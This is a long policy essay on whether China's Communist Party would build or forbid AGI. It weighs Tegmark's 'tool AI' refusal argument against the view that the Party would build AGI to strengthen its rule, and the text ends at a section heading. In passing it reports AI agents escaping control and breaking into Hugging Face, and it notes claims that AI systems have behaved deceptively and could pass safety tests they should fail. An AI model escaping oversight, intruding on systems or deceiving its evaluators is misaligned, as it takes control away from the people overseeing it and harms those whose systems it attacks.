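# Would China build AGI or suppress it? Chinese incentives and the idea of a US-China AI race

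## The question and the background it needs

Analysts disagree about what the Chinese Communist Party ("the Party") would do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Some think the Party would forbid AGI because it wants control and could not control such a system. Others think the same desire for control would lead the Party to build AGI.

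The dispute would interest mainly China specialists if American policy did not lean on the answer. In September 2026 the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, set out a line of reasoning that he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety:

1. The United States must slow AI development before somebody builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It cannot slow down unless China does.
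3. China will not slow down.
4. So the United States cannot slow down.

Politicians use shorter versions of this argument. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on September 15 that a moratorium on AI would make the US lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state tabloid *Global Times*. Three days earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had made a softer version of the argument in an essay. He called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, but argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody she spoke to seemed to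 have a clear answer.

Both versions depend heavily on what China will do, but many of the people who rely on the argument have never studied that question. They defend an American strategy based on a claim about China while telling Thompson that they are not experts on the country.

### Four questions that people run together

"Would China build AGI?" packs four questions into one, and a person can answer them differently without contradiction.

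*Does China want AGI?* is a question about both intentions and timing, because someone may want AGI the way people want fusion power, as something for a later decade. The newsletter ChinaTalk reserves the term "AGI-pilled" for people who expect AI to surpass humans at essentially all cognitive work within years and think this justifies very large investment now.

Whether China's rulers would forbid AGI is a separate question from how much they want it. A government can be lukewarm about AGI and still let companies pursue it, or want AGI and still ban particular designs.

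Whether China could build AGI depends on its chips, money and researchers, and can't be determined from Xi Jinping's speeches. Chinese models currently trail American ones by some months on general tests.

*Is the competition a race?* Two countries that both want AGI and can build it are in a race only if they share a goal and each adjusts its pace to the other's.

The answers affect different parts of the American argument. If the Party would forbid AGI, China might stop on its own, and the claim that it will not slow down fails. If China cannot build AGI, its wishes matter much less, and the United States need not wait for China before slowing down. If Chinese developers are rushing mainly because American ones are, an American slowdown might change China's pace.

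People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. The oldest example dates from 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles took notice at once. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. The plan was evidence that China wanted to lead in AI as its officials then understood it. According to Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, they thought mostly of specific applications, such as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and industrial automation. Yet people still cite the plan as evidence of a race to AGI. When ChinaTalk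 staged a debate on that question in early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", the Believer opened with the 2017 plan.

Qian describes the general habit well. People mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole landscape.

### The vocabulary

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. But in 2026 President Trump uses the word as another name for AI in general, a habit that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* mocks, so an American official who talks about "super intelligence" may mean ordinary chatbots.

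Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which can then continue the research. In *China is scared of AI*, the analyst Kyle Chan (2026) explains the fear that this loop could speed up development until humans lose control of it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. This can happen even if the system is neither malicious nor conscious.

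Compute is the computing power, mainly advanced chips, that developers need to train and run models. Export controls are the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China; the important ones for AI date from October 2022. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer who is behind use some of the leader's work. In his essay, Amodei called for a crackdown on distillation and tighter export controls.

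An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which can make a large practical difference. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Openness also lets others modify and share these models with little oversight.

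### Who decides in China

The Party sets the direction and the state carries it out. Xi Jinping leads the Party as General Secretary. The Politburo ranks below him, and it includes a small Standing Committee, which The Wire China calls the country's top governing body. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, runs the ministries.

The Central Science and Technology Commission is a Party body that ranks above the ministries on science and technology. The leadership created it in March 2023 to oversee the drive for technological self-reliance. Outsiders did not know who headed it until the following year, when state media named Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, according to the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body*. Ding ranks sixth on the Standing Committee and still held the post in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Senior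 Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026). The University of California's research institute IGCC (2025) interprets the commission as tightening Party command over research.

Below that level, several agencies compete. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a Party office and a state regulator, polices online content and registers AI services. The Ministry of Science and Technology led work on the 2017 plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing and electronics, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handles economic planning. The Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, has recently taken a public interest in AI.

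No single agency controls all AI policy. The agencies' relative influence shifts, and Singer and Sheehan tie the shifts to how strong China's leaders feel. The science ministry led during the permissive years after 2017. The CAC took over during the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, when officials believed that China had caught up. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the economy weakened, the NDRC gained influence. The order in which agencies sign a document is one sign of their rank. On the 2023 rules for generative AI, the NDRC signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five others. Eight agencies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), with the industry ministry (MIIT) signing first and the NDRC third.

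Local governments also hand out subsidies and set targets based on slogans from the capital. For example, Liaoning Province responded to the national "AI+" campaign, which promotes AI in every industry, with a plan for an AI sector worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

The laboratories, mostly private, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, choose what to train and can push back against the state. Baidu quietly lobbied against the strict first draft of the generative AI rules, and the final version was milder. But the state can also pressure the laboratories. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, provincial officials reportedly began to screen its investors, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports. A founder's declared ambition is therefore good evidence about his company but rather weak evidence about the Politburo, which could stop him if it chose.

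### How much a Chinese text is worth

Chinese official writing is impersonal. The drafter writes in somebody else's name, and accountability rests with the institution, as Zhao, in *Ghostwriters of Reform*, explains. A reader therefore has to know who issued a text before its wording means much. Roughly in descending order of authority:

1. **Laws and regulations.** These bind companies, but only in their final form. The CAC's draft of April 2023 demanded "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data, which no developer could have managed. By July, after scholars and companies had objected, regulators had softened it.
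2. **Plans and opinions from the Party centre and the State Council.** An "opinion" here is an instruction to lower offices and has nothing to do with somebody's point of view. Such directives carry the authority of the whole leadership and oblige local officials to act. The current Five-Year Plan, which DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes as a central orienting document for policy through 2030, belongs here. Opinions from ministries rank lower.
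3. **Politburo readouts and speeches by top leaders.** A readout is the official summary of a meeting. At a "study session" an outside expert lectures the Politburo and Xi then speaks, and CSIS treats the choice of topic as an important signal of what the leadership cares about. The language stays general. In the readout that Geopolitechs translated in *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, Xi calls AI a strategic technology and admits to shortcomings in basic theory.
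4. **Articles in Party journals and newspapers.** The byline matters as much as the outlet. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, listed the great-power technology contest among six threats to China in an April 2026 article in *Qiushi*, which Trivium China (2026) calls the Party's top theory journal. In September he published a longer warning about AI in the CAC's own magazine, as Bloomberg reported in *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Both show how a minister thinks, and neither is an order.
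5. **Pieces by scholars and commentators, wherever they appear.** In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is watching super AI"), a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and the scientist Zeng Yi. It shows that editors allow the subject. It does not commit the Party to Zeng's views.

Texts with little authority cause most of the trouble, because they can appear on an authoritative publication's website. *Qiushi*'s website also hosts material that never appeared in the journal. In June 2026 it carried *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), essays by three invited scholars from the magazine *Hongqi Wengao*. One of the scholars dismisses panic about machines replacing people and insists that AI is a tool of production. In July the site carried *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the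 blame if AI gets out of control?"), in which the commentator Zhong Yan writes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. If these pieces are cited simply as "*Qiushi*", either one could be mistaken for the Party's view of fears about AI.

Official interpretation can also make a text seem to say more than it does. The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2025 AI safety framework added a principle about preventing loss of control. The Straits Times notes that the link between this principle and threats to human survival came from a later expert commentary on the regulator's website.

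Specialists disagree about how to interpret statements even when they appear in an authoritative outlet. In November 2026 the journal *Qiushi* itself warned that AI might come to threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

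### Why outsiders get it wrong

Some of the difficulty comes from secrecy. American intelligence agencies have regarded China as a "hard target" since 1949 (Victor 2024, *China's Thickening Information Fog*), and analysts outside government have less information. Published documents are also vague, which may have more to do with disagreement between departments than with hiding things from foreigners. An official at China's central bank explained in Caixin Global's *PBOC Official* (2019) that drafters from different departments often find, when they meet to sign a paper, that they disagree, and he suspected that this is why some documents leave out the hard problems. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean just "general-purpose AI", which makes documents that use it harder to interpret.

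Outsiders also make the mistake of treating China as a monolith, which was the closing complaint about the question "Is China racing to AGI?" in ChinaTalk's staged debate. They then tend to take the loudest voice as the view of the whole country. When China's foreign ministry called Amodei's essay "fearmongering" and the *Global Times* called it a Cold War script, some Americans concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety outright. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, 2026) instead found scepticism in Chinese technical and policy circles, rather than outright rejection. Amodei's essay had combined a proposal for pacing AI development with an attack on the Party, and the paper points out that the official replies dealt overwhelmingly with what he had written about China and hardly discussed pacing.

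Observers misread China when they assume that people there think about AGI as they do. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret every development as a step toward AGI, but that China's political leaders don't think in those terms. Chan complains that AI safety experts assume the Chinese share their worries. It would be just as lazy to assume that nobody in China thinks about AGI, and Thompson reports that people are becoming less certain of this as they learn more about the aims of Chinese laboratories.

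In late 2026, sia.ru told Russian readers in *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* that "Chinese experts" saw no need to slow AI down. The article was based on one expert, Gao Wen, a laboratory director who advises the government on AI strategy. Gao had said that development comes first, but he had also said that restrictions should apply to systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals, which are the systems that people who want a slowdown fear.

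## The argument that the Party would refuse an AI it cannot control

Some Western writers expect the Party to go further than Gao Wen and prohibit outright any AI that it could not control. Their reasoning, the refusal argument, runs like this:

1. The Party values its hold on power above everything else.
2. Nobody who builds AGI could control it, and that includes the Party.
3. The Party will see this in time.
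4. It can stop its own companies.
5. So the Party will forbid AGI, whatever the United States does.

The last clause explains the argument's appeal. Most proposals for slowing AI down require a treaty and some way to detect violations, while this one only requires an authoritarian government to act in its own interest.

### Tegmark and "tool AI"

Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 asking laboratories to pause the development of advanced AI. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) criticizes a strategy that Amodei calls the "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its rivals, and share the benefits with countries that support it. Tegmark thinks this would make China race too. He calls the result a "suicide race" because he expects whoever finishes first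 to lose control of the AI, which would be a loss for everyone.

His case for the second premise is mostly that nobody has a plan for controlling AGI. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish one. He says any company that claims to have a secret plan is lying, since it would want the winner's AGI under control even if it lost the race, and so would have reason to publish. He describes most "alignment" work as training language models not to produce harmful outputs, without changing their underlying goals. He also expects the first AGI to be a hybrid, a language model joined to long-term memory, code compilers and other tools, and he thinks research on controlling hybrids has barely begun.

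He wants "tool AI" instead, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals. Each country would set safety standards, as it already does for medicines and aircraft, and companies could sell any tool that met them. The standards would be numerical. Makers of jet engines must quantify the failure rate, which is currently below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear operators the risk of a meltdown. Nobody can give such a figure for AGI, so it would stay off the market like an unapproved drug. For systems that might escape control, the standards would cover development as well as sale, as they do for research that could cause a pandemic.

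Governments adopt standards like these to protect themselves, and Tegmark bases his view of China on that. When readers of the essay asked about a Sino-American agreement, he answered that each country would hold back from AGI even without one, because the Party has no interest in letting a Chinese company disempower it. He told CNBC in late 2024 that Beijing would have reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist. Davies's *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* reports the same idea from a conference in Lisbon, that China and America each restrain their own companies, and neither does so to please the other. In this account, international coordination comes afterwards, when both governments start to worry about a country like North Korea.

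Tegmark admits that this hasn't happened yet. He says a disinformation campaign, which he compares to the tobacco industry's, has persuaded leaders in both countries that a way to control AI will be found in time. His third premise is therefore a forecast about what the Party will learn.

### An earlier version that predicted badly

In spring 2023 a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, denied that there was any US-China race to AGI. Half of its case was that China lacked the resources, since it could no longer buy the most advanced chips after the export controls of October 2022 and had failed for decades to make its own.

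The other half was political. The Party wants stability above all, and no developer knew how to guarantee that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would never mention a forbidden subject, so any powerful Chinese model would eventually mention the Tiananmen Square massacre. The author expected Chinese companies either to keep their models weak or to release a strong one, which would cause a scandal and lead the government to shut it down. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023, which prohibited generated content that subverts state power, seemed to confirm this.

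Regulators instead softened the draft, and Chinese laboratories went on to release strong models. The post had treated control as all or nothing, but the Party was evidently willing to accept chatbots that mostly stay within bounds. Tegmark could fairly say that his problem is different, because a censor can delete an embarrassing answer and punish the company, but nobody can undo a permanent loss of control. Still, the episode should make people wary of concluding that the Party will forbid AI simply because it wants control.

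One reader objected at the time that the post relied on China's stated preferences rather than those revealed by its actions. He compared it to the claim that Russia had no plans to invade Ukraine. China had built 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, did a lot of research on language models, and had strong systems for generating images and video. He expected China to continue even if the United States stopped.

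The principle is sound, but this evidence doesn't settle much about AGI. Training large language models shows that a country wants those models, not that it wants AGI. The research is also better evidence about the laboratories than about the Politburo. And the post's author relied mainly on reasoning about what the Party *ought* to want, given what keeps it in power, rather than on official declarations. The weakness of that method is that someone else can start from the same interest in staying in power and arrive at the opposite policy.

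### What Musk told the officials

Tegmark's evidence that the Party can come to see the danger is a story he heard from Elon Musk. Tegmark told CNBC that Musk had a high-level meeting with Chinese officials in early 2023 and warned them that if somebody built AGI, the superintelligence would control China, not the Party. Some of the officials had never thought about this and reacted strongly, according to Tegmark, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

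In an audio conversation with the presidential candidate Robert F. Kennedy Jr. on June 5, 2023, Elon Musk said he had warned China's senior leaders that an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligence developed there would endanger the government's sovereignty. He said he thought they took the warning to heart, and that China would be "initiating" AI regulation, according to The National's *Elon Musk says China looking to initiate AI regulations* (2023). He repeated the story to two members of Congress on July 12. Butts, in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’*, quotes him as saying that the warning resonated because no government wants a digital superintelligence to unseat it.

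The second half of the story does not survive a look at the calendar.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2021 | China issues binding rules on recommendation algorithms |
| November 25, 2022 | China issues binding rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media |
| April 11, 2023 | The CAC publishes draft rules on generative AI |
| May 23, 2023 | The CAC approves the final rules at an internal meeting |
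| May 31, 2023 | Musk reportedly meets Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang in Beijing |
| June 1, 2023 | Musk flies home from Shanghai |
| July 13, 2023 | The CAC and six other agencies publish the final rules |
| August 15, 2023 | The rules take effect |

The dates of the trip come from MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023), and the earlier regulatory dates come from Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). China already had two binding sets of AI rules before Musk arrived, and Sheehan traces the older one to a Party backlash against ByteDance's news apps in 2017. The draft rules on generative AI had been public for seven weeks. According to their official text, the final rules were approved on May 23, about a week before Musk landed. They were published six weeks after his meeting with Ding, so "less than a month" is also wrong.

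One document did appear during the visit, a State Council legislative plan that listed a draft AI law. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2023) dates it to May 31, the day Musk met Ding, so it can hardly have been a response to him.

The content of the rules, like their timing, fits this argument poorly. The final version exempts research and development that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that regulators added the exemption after public comment on the April draft, and that it greatly lightened the burden on companies developing models. A government afraid of superintelligence would worry about research first. Nearly three years later, in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasted California's new law, which makes companies plan for an AI that exceeds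 human control, with China's rules, which concentrate on information and data protection.

Musk's account still has some value as evidence that some officials had not considered the danger and were struck by it when somebody raised it. But Musk has a Tesla factory in Shanghai and acknowledged on the July call that he had "some vested interest" in China. His account also doesn't cover what the officials did next. Mike Gallagher, the Republican congressman who then chaired the House committee on the Party, told Musk on the same call that even if Chinese leaders took the warning to heart, it would not be enough to slow them down. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reports Gallagher's fear that Xi would use AI to cement "totalitarian control".

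### Does wanting power lead to refusal?

Hardly anyone disputes that the Party puts its own rule first, but that doesn't mean it would refuse to build AGI. Suppose officials believe that building AGI carries a one-in-ten chance of losing control of it, and that leaving AGI to the Americans carries a three-in-ten chance of ending Party rule. A leadership that cared only about staying in power would build it. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* made this point without the numbers, arguing that leaders in either country may accept some chance of a runaway AGI if the alternative is that the other side takes over.

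Tegmark has a good answer as long as the second premise holds completely. If nobody can control AGI, the Americans can't use theirs against China, and building a second uncontrollable AGI in China would protect no one. But the answer works only if officials are nearly certain that control is impossible. If they think it is merely difficult, they again have a reason to gamble on building AGI.

Party officials need not be certain that they would lose control of an AGI. Tegmark points out that Amodei and other supporters of the entente agree that machines smarter than humans could take over, but predict that they will keep control of theirs. If well-informed people in San Francisco can hold both beliefs, so can an official in Beijing. Several commenters defended this optimism with plans such as training an AI on examples of human values before it becomes very capable, or building it from the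 start to follow instructions. Tegmark replied to one of them that the plan contained no proofs or even numerical bounds on risk, and that we demand such bounds for far less dangerous things.

The best defence of the premise compares the Party's motives with those of an American company. The company has investors to please and strong reasons to believe its own safety claims. The Party already rules the whole country, so it has more to lose and less need to take risks. This seems right for a secure leadership that thinks it has time, but it is much less convincing for one that thinks it is losing ground to a rival.

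The internet is a weak precedent against this argument. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that people also predicted the Party would hold back the internet because it threatened Party rule, and that they were wrong. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what it may do at home. A defender of the refusal argument can reply that the internet never acted on its own. The Party could censor it because people ran the servers and feared the police, which would not help much against an AI that had escaped.

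### Seeing the danger in time

A government has no reason to forbid something it does not expect to exist. Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, but that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines. This resembles Tegmark's tool AI strategy, but Chan attributes it to a shortage of computing power and capital and to Beijing's policy priorities, and does not mention fear of losing control. If China is building tools because it lacks chips, it may behave differently once it has them.

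Officials might also recognise the danger only after somebody has built the system. The LessWrong reader who brought up Ukraine asked why anyone fears an AI catastrophe if people will reliably notice that a powerful AI is misaligned and decline to use it. Those who do fear one generally expect the builders to miss the signs or ignore them, so the refusal argument depends on the Party catching signs that American laboratories would not.

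Warnings may even backfire. Another commenter on *The Hopium Wars* described people who want a dangerous AI so that they know what their enemies might soon have, and who expect to study it safely in a sealed laboratory. The more dangerous you tell them it is, the more they will spend on getting one, unless you can also persuade them that it would escape.

The Party could refuse an AI it cannot control without being able to detect hidden goals in a neural network, because it habitually distrusts anything that might rival it. China's 2025 AI safety framework already includes a principle about preventing loss of control, the idea that Musk's listeners had supposedly missed. This makes officials more likely to recognise the problem before it is too late, though the principle falls well short of a prohibition.

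### Stopping the companies, and everyone else

The fourth premise is the best supported. During the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, the Party showed that it could humble very rich men, and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for a time.

It is less clear whether the Party would want to do that to China's AI companies. Singer and Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) point out that the two main drivers of Chinese AI policy had begun to move in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, with confidence in the country's technology up and the economy weak. Confidence makes Beijing more inclined to tighten control, but a weak economy makes the economic cost of doing so harder to bear. They conclude that Beijing's next moves have become harder to predict, which is a problem for an argument that relies on predicting one of them.

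Companies are also not the only possible builders of AGI. As one commenter told Tegmark, a government can apply strict standards to consumer products while its army pursues AGI in secret. Another worried that a ban would become harder to enforce over time. If hardware and algorithms keep improving, small private data centres may be able to train an AGI within ten years, and home computers may later, so governments would have to inspect ever smaller machines. Enforcement is probably less of a problem for China than for most countries, because the state already watches its citizens and companies closely. The possibility of a secret military project is harder to answer, because although the Party can order its army to stop, it would be stopping a project it had chosen to start.

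A ban at home also cannot protect the Party from an AGI built abroad. In spring 2026, Tegmark joined two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, at a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Pekingnology summarises its theme as risks that no country can manage alone. If that is true, a Party that accepted every premise of the argument would still care a lot about AI development in California. It might forbid AGI at home and then bargain hard to stop it elsewhere, which is roughly the sequence Tegmark hopes for. The claim that the Party would refuse AGI "whatever the United States does" therefore applies at most to its domestic decision.

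### Where does a tool stop?

If the Party wanted tools but not AGI, it would need to tell them apart. Tegmark's definition gives regulators little help, because it makes "controllable" part of what "tool" means, and readers complained that this begs the question. It is easy to show that people can control AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. It is harder to show this for a general assistant that runs somebody's daily affairs, which has the larger market. One reader asked which category OpenAI's reasoning model o1, then new, belonged in. Another noted that people usually use "tool AI" for systems that don't act independently, whereas Tegmark's definition would include an independent agent if somebody could control it.

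One commenter warned that even a harmless superassistant, built as a tool, could write the code for a dangerous AI after a single request. Tegmark agreed and said that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted superassistants and allow more limited ones.

Tegmark's general reply is that the company bears the burden of proof, as it does in aviation and medicine. The regulator doesn't have to find the exact point where tools end. It can set the limit cautiously low and refuse any system whose maker has not shown it to be safe. This is a reasonable way to handle a blurry boundary, but safety is hard to show. Tegmark writes that current methods of testing language models from the outside are probably inadequate and that many AI systems have already behaved deceptively. If so, a system that should have failed the test could pass it, and a Party that sincerely wanted only tools could approve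 an AGI by mistake.

### Three things "suppress" can mean

People who say that the Party would suppress AGI may have any of three policies in mind.

The Party could ban all AGI research in China. The argument's premises give little support for this, since a ban would also stop the work on control that might one day make AGI safe. Tegmark wants companies to do that work, and he expects the profits from an approved AGI to motivate them. The 2023 rules, by contrast, exempted research.

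The Party could **cap capability** by letting research continue but forbidding anyone to build a system above some limit. This is close to Tegmark's proposal. It depends on finding a workable limit, and it lasts only until officials believe, perhaps too early, that somebody has solved the control problem.

Or it could **allow AGI only in state custody**, by moving the work from private companies to government or military laboratories. A Party that distrusted its companies but trusted itself would choose this, and could do so without accepting the second premise. Schaefer's forecast, in which China pursues AGI and restricts its use at home, could easily take this form.

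For the United States, a cap and a state programme are close to opposites, because a cap leaves China without AGI and a state programme puts it directly in the Party's hands. In either case, though, the first signs might be that a leading laboratory stops releasing models, its researchers stop publishing and its founder stops giving interviews. An American who expected the Party to refuse AGI could therefore mistake the start of a secret state project for that refusal.

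## The argument that the Party would build AGI to strengthen its rule

A Party that feared losing power might also decide that AGI was the best way to keep it. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail*, an essay on the contest over superintelligence, warns that authoritarian governments could use such a system to conquer the world and to enforce total control at home. Applied to China, the instrument argument runs like this:

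1. AI already helps the Chinese state watch people, censor them and plan.
2. More capable AI would do these jobs better.
3. The Party expects to bind its models to its own values.
4. Falling behind a rival would itself threaten the Party's rule.
5. So the Party will build AGI.

The refusal argument depends on officials foreseeing a danger that many American engineers dismiss. This argument is easier to believe because it assumes only that officials want more of what they already buy. But it extrapolates from tools on sale today to a system that nobody has built.

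### What AI already does for the police

*The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how the Party uses large language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025) draws on press accounts of AI that tracks people's online activity and recommends sentences to courts.

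It is harder to find out whether any of this keeps people from protesting. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition by four economists. They collected news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They used a finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts to identify which local police forces had bought facial recognition, and a software registry to see what the suppliers went on to make. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

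When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both, so the economists also looked at unrest that they could trace to the weather. On a day when people elsewhere in China are protesting, thunder can affect whether a crowd gathers locally, and it has no obvious connection with police budgets. This unrest also led to more purchases, with a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

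To learn whether the purchases curbed unrest, they compared how places with more and less facial recognition responded to weather that favours unrest. Comparing only the amount of unrest would have been misleading, because the police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble. Where the police had one standard deviation more of it, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where the police had large stocks of both the software and high-resolution cameras, the effect was less than half as large. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did the AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought.

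The companies gained too. Within two years of its first police contract signed after unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Winning such a contract also roughly tripled a firm's chance of starting to export. The police get a better tool, and the industry gets money and data it can use to make the next one. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a similar loop, but adds that censorship can hold back the research the loop depends on.

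The finding that facial recognition suppresses unrest is less secure than the finding that police buy it. The result is not statistically significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions of the main calculation, although it is in the version with every control. The weather is random, but police chose where to build up their stocks of the technology, so some other feature of those places could explain part of the effect. The size of the weather-based estimate of purchases is also uncertain because it depends on a random step in the computation; the median across 100 repetitions was 0.24. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

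### From a camera to an AGI

Even if the study's numbers are all right, the Party might not gain from AGI in the same way. Facial recognition only identifies faces, and police can ignore a result they distrust. An AGI would be useful because it could make plans and carry them out, and the same ability would let it work against its owner.

The buyers also differ. Local police bought a finished product after trouble had broken out, whereas the national leadership would have to decide whether to build AGI, which does not exist, at an unknown cost.

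A thriving surveillance industry does not necessarily bring a country closer to AGI, either. Beraja and colleagues call most of the new software "micro-inventions", meaning small additions to a known technology. Because they looked only at facial-recognition companies, they could not tell whether the boom drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI.

There is still a decent case that more capable AI would help the Party more. After police departments bought facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks, presumably because someone has to interpret the software's results. An AGI could do that desk work too. It could also read every message in full instead of searching for forbidden words. And if machines could carry out the Party's orders, it would have less to fear from soldiers refusing to shoot.

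That last advantage belongs to the ruler, though, not to the Party as a whole. A leader with an obedient AGI would no longer need the generals, ministers and provincial secretaries whose cooperation he needs today. These officials can foresee this, so one of them might want facial recognition in every city and still not want Xi to have an AGI, though he may be unable to object.

### Growth, workers, self-reliance and weapons

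The Party also keeps power by making people richer. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces the Party's faith in technology to Deng Xiaoping, who from 1978 treated science as the driver of agriculture, industry and defence. By the early 2020s the economy was roughly a hundred times larger than in the late 1970s. Bequelin says that Chinese people associate science with the country's rescue from foreign aggression and internal collapse, and that this shapes how the state and society approach AI.

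In January 2024, Xi told the Politburo that he wanted to break away from the growth model of the past 40 years, according to *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), an essay in The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site. His slogan for the replacement is "new quality productive forces", meaning disruptive breakthroughs and not just better versions of existing products. The national "AI+" campaign has the same aim.

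China's population has been shrinking since 2022 and its workforce is ageing, so automation looks more attractive there than in a country with many young job-seekers. But AGI would do far more than replace retiring workers. The Strategist cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI and related technologies could displace about 26% of existing Chinese jobs over two decades, and describes this as a threat to the unwritten bargain between the Party and the public. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di expects AI to bring the abundance that Marx promised under communism. He also fears a society divided between those who control AI and those it controls, which would conflict with the Party's communist ideology.

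Self-reliance is a simpler motive. In June 2024 Xi complained that other countries controlled some of China's key technologies. American export controls on chips have made that complaint hard to dismiss, and they give Beijing a reason to develop its own chips and models even if nobody there cares about AGI.

China's armed forces want AI for much the same reason as other armies, to gain an advantage over a stronger opponent. Xi hopes it will let the People's Liberation Army complete several stages of modernisation at once. Chinese military analysts write about "intelligentised warfare", in which AI would help to control the will of the enemy's top decision-makers. This suggests an ambition beyond better drones. But commanders need weapons that obey, so their interest in AGI depends on whether they think it would obey them.

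AI well short of AGI could do much to meet all of these needs. A factory can automate its welding, and a navy can improve its targeting, without a machine that matches people at every kind of thinking. If the Party has a reason to want AGI in particular, it is probably fear that the Americans will get it.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines an extreme form of this fear. If China expected the United States to reach superintelligence alone, it would also expect either the fall of the Party or the end of China as a great power. But the essay also points out that the size of the gap matters, because there is no finish line at which a one-week lead decides everything. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its power in this way.

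This weakens the case that China would rush to build AGI. A leadership that only needs to avoid falling far behind can let the Americans spend money on dead ends, then copy what works. Fear of falling behind also has little effect unless the leadership believes that superintelligence is coming soon. *The free world must prevail* describes what will happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that the Party had not yet done so when the essay appeared.

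### Loading a model with the right values

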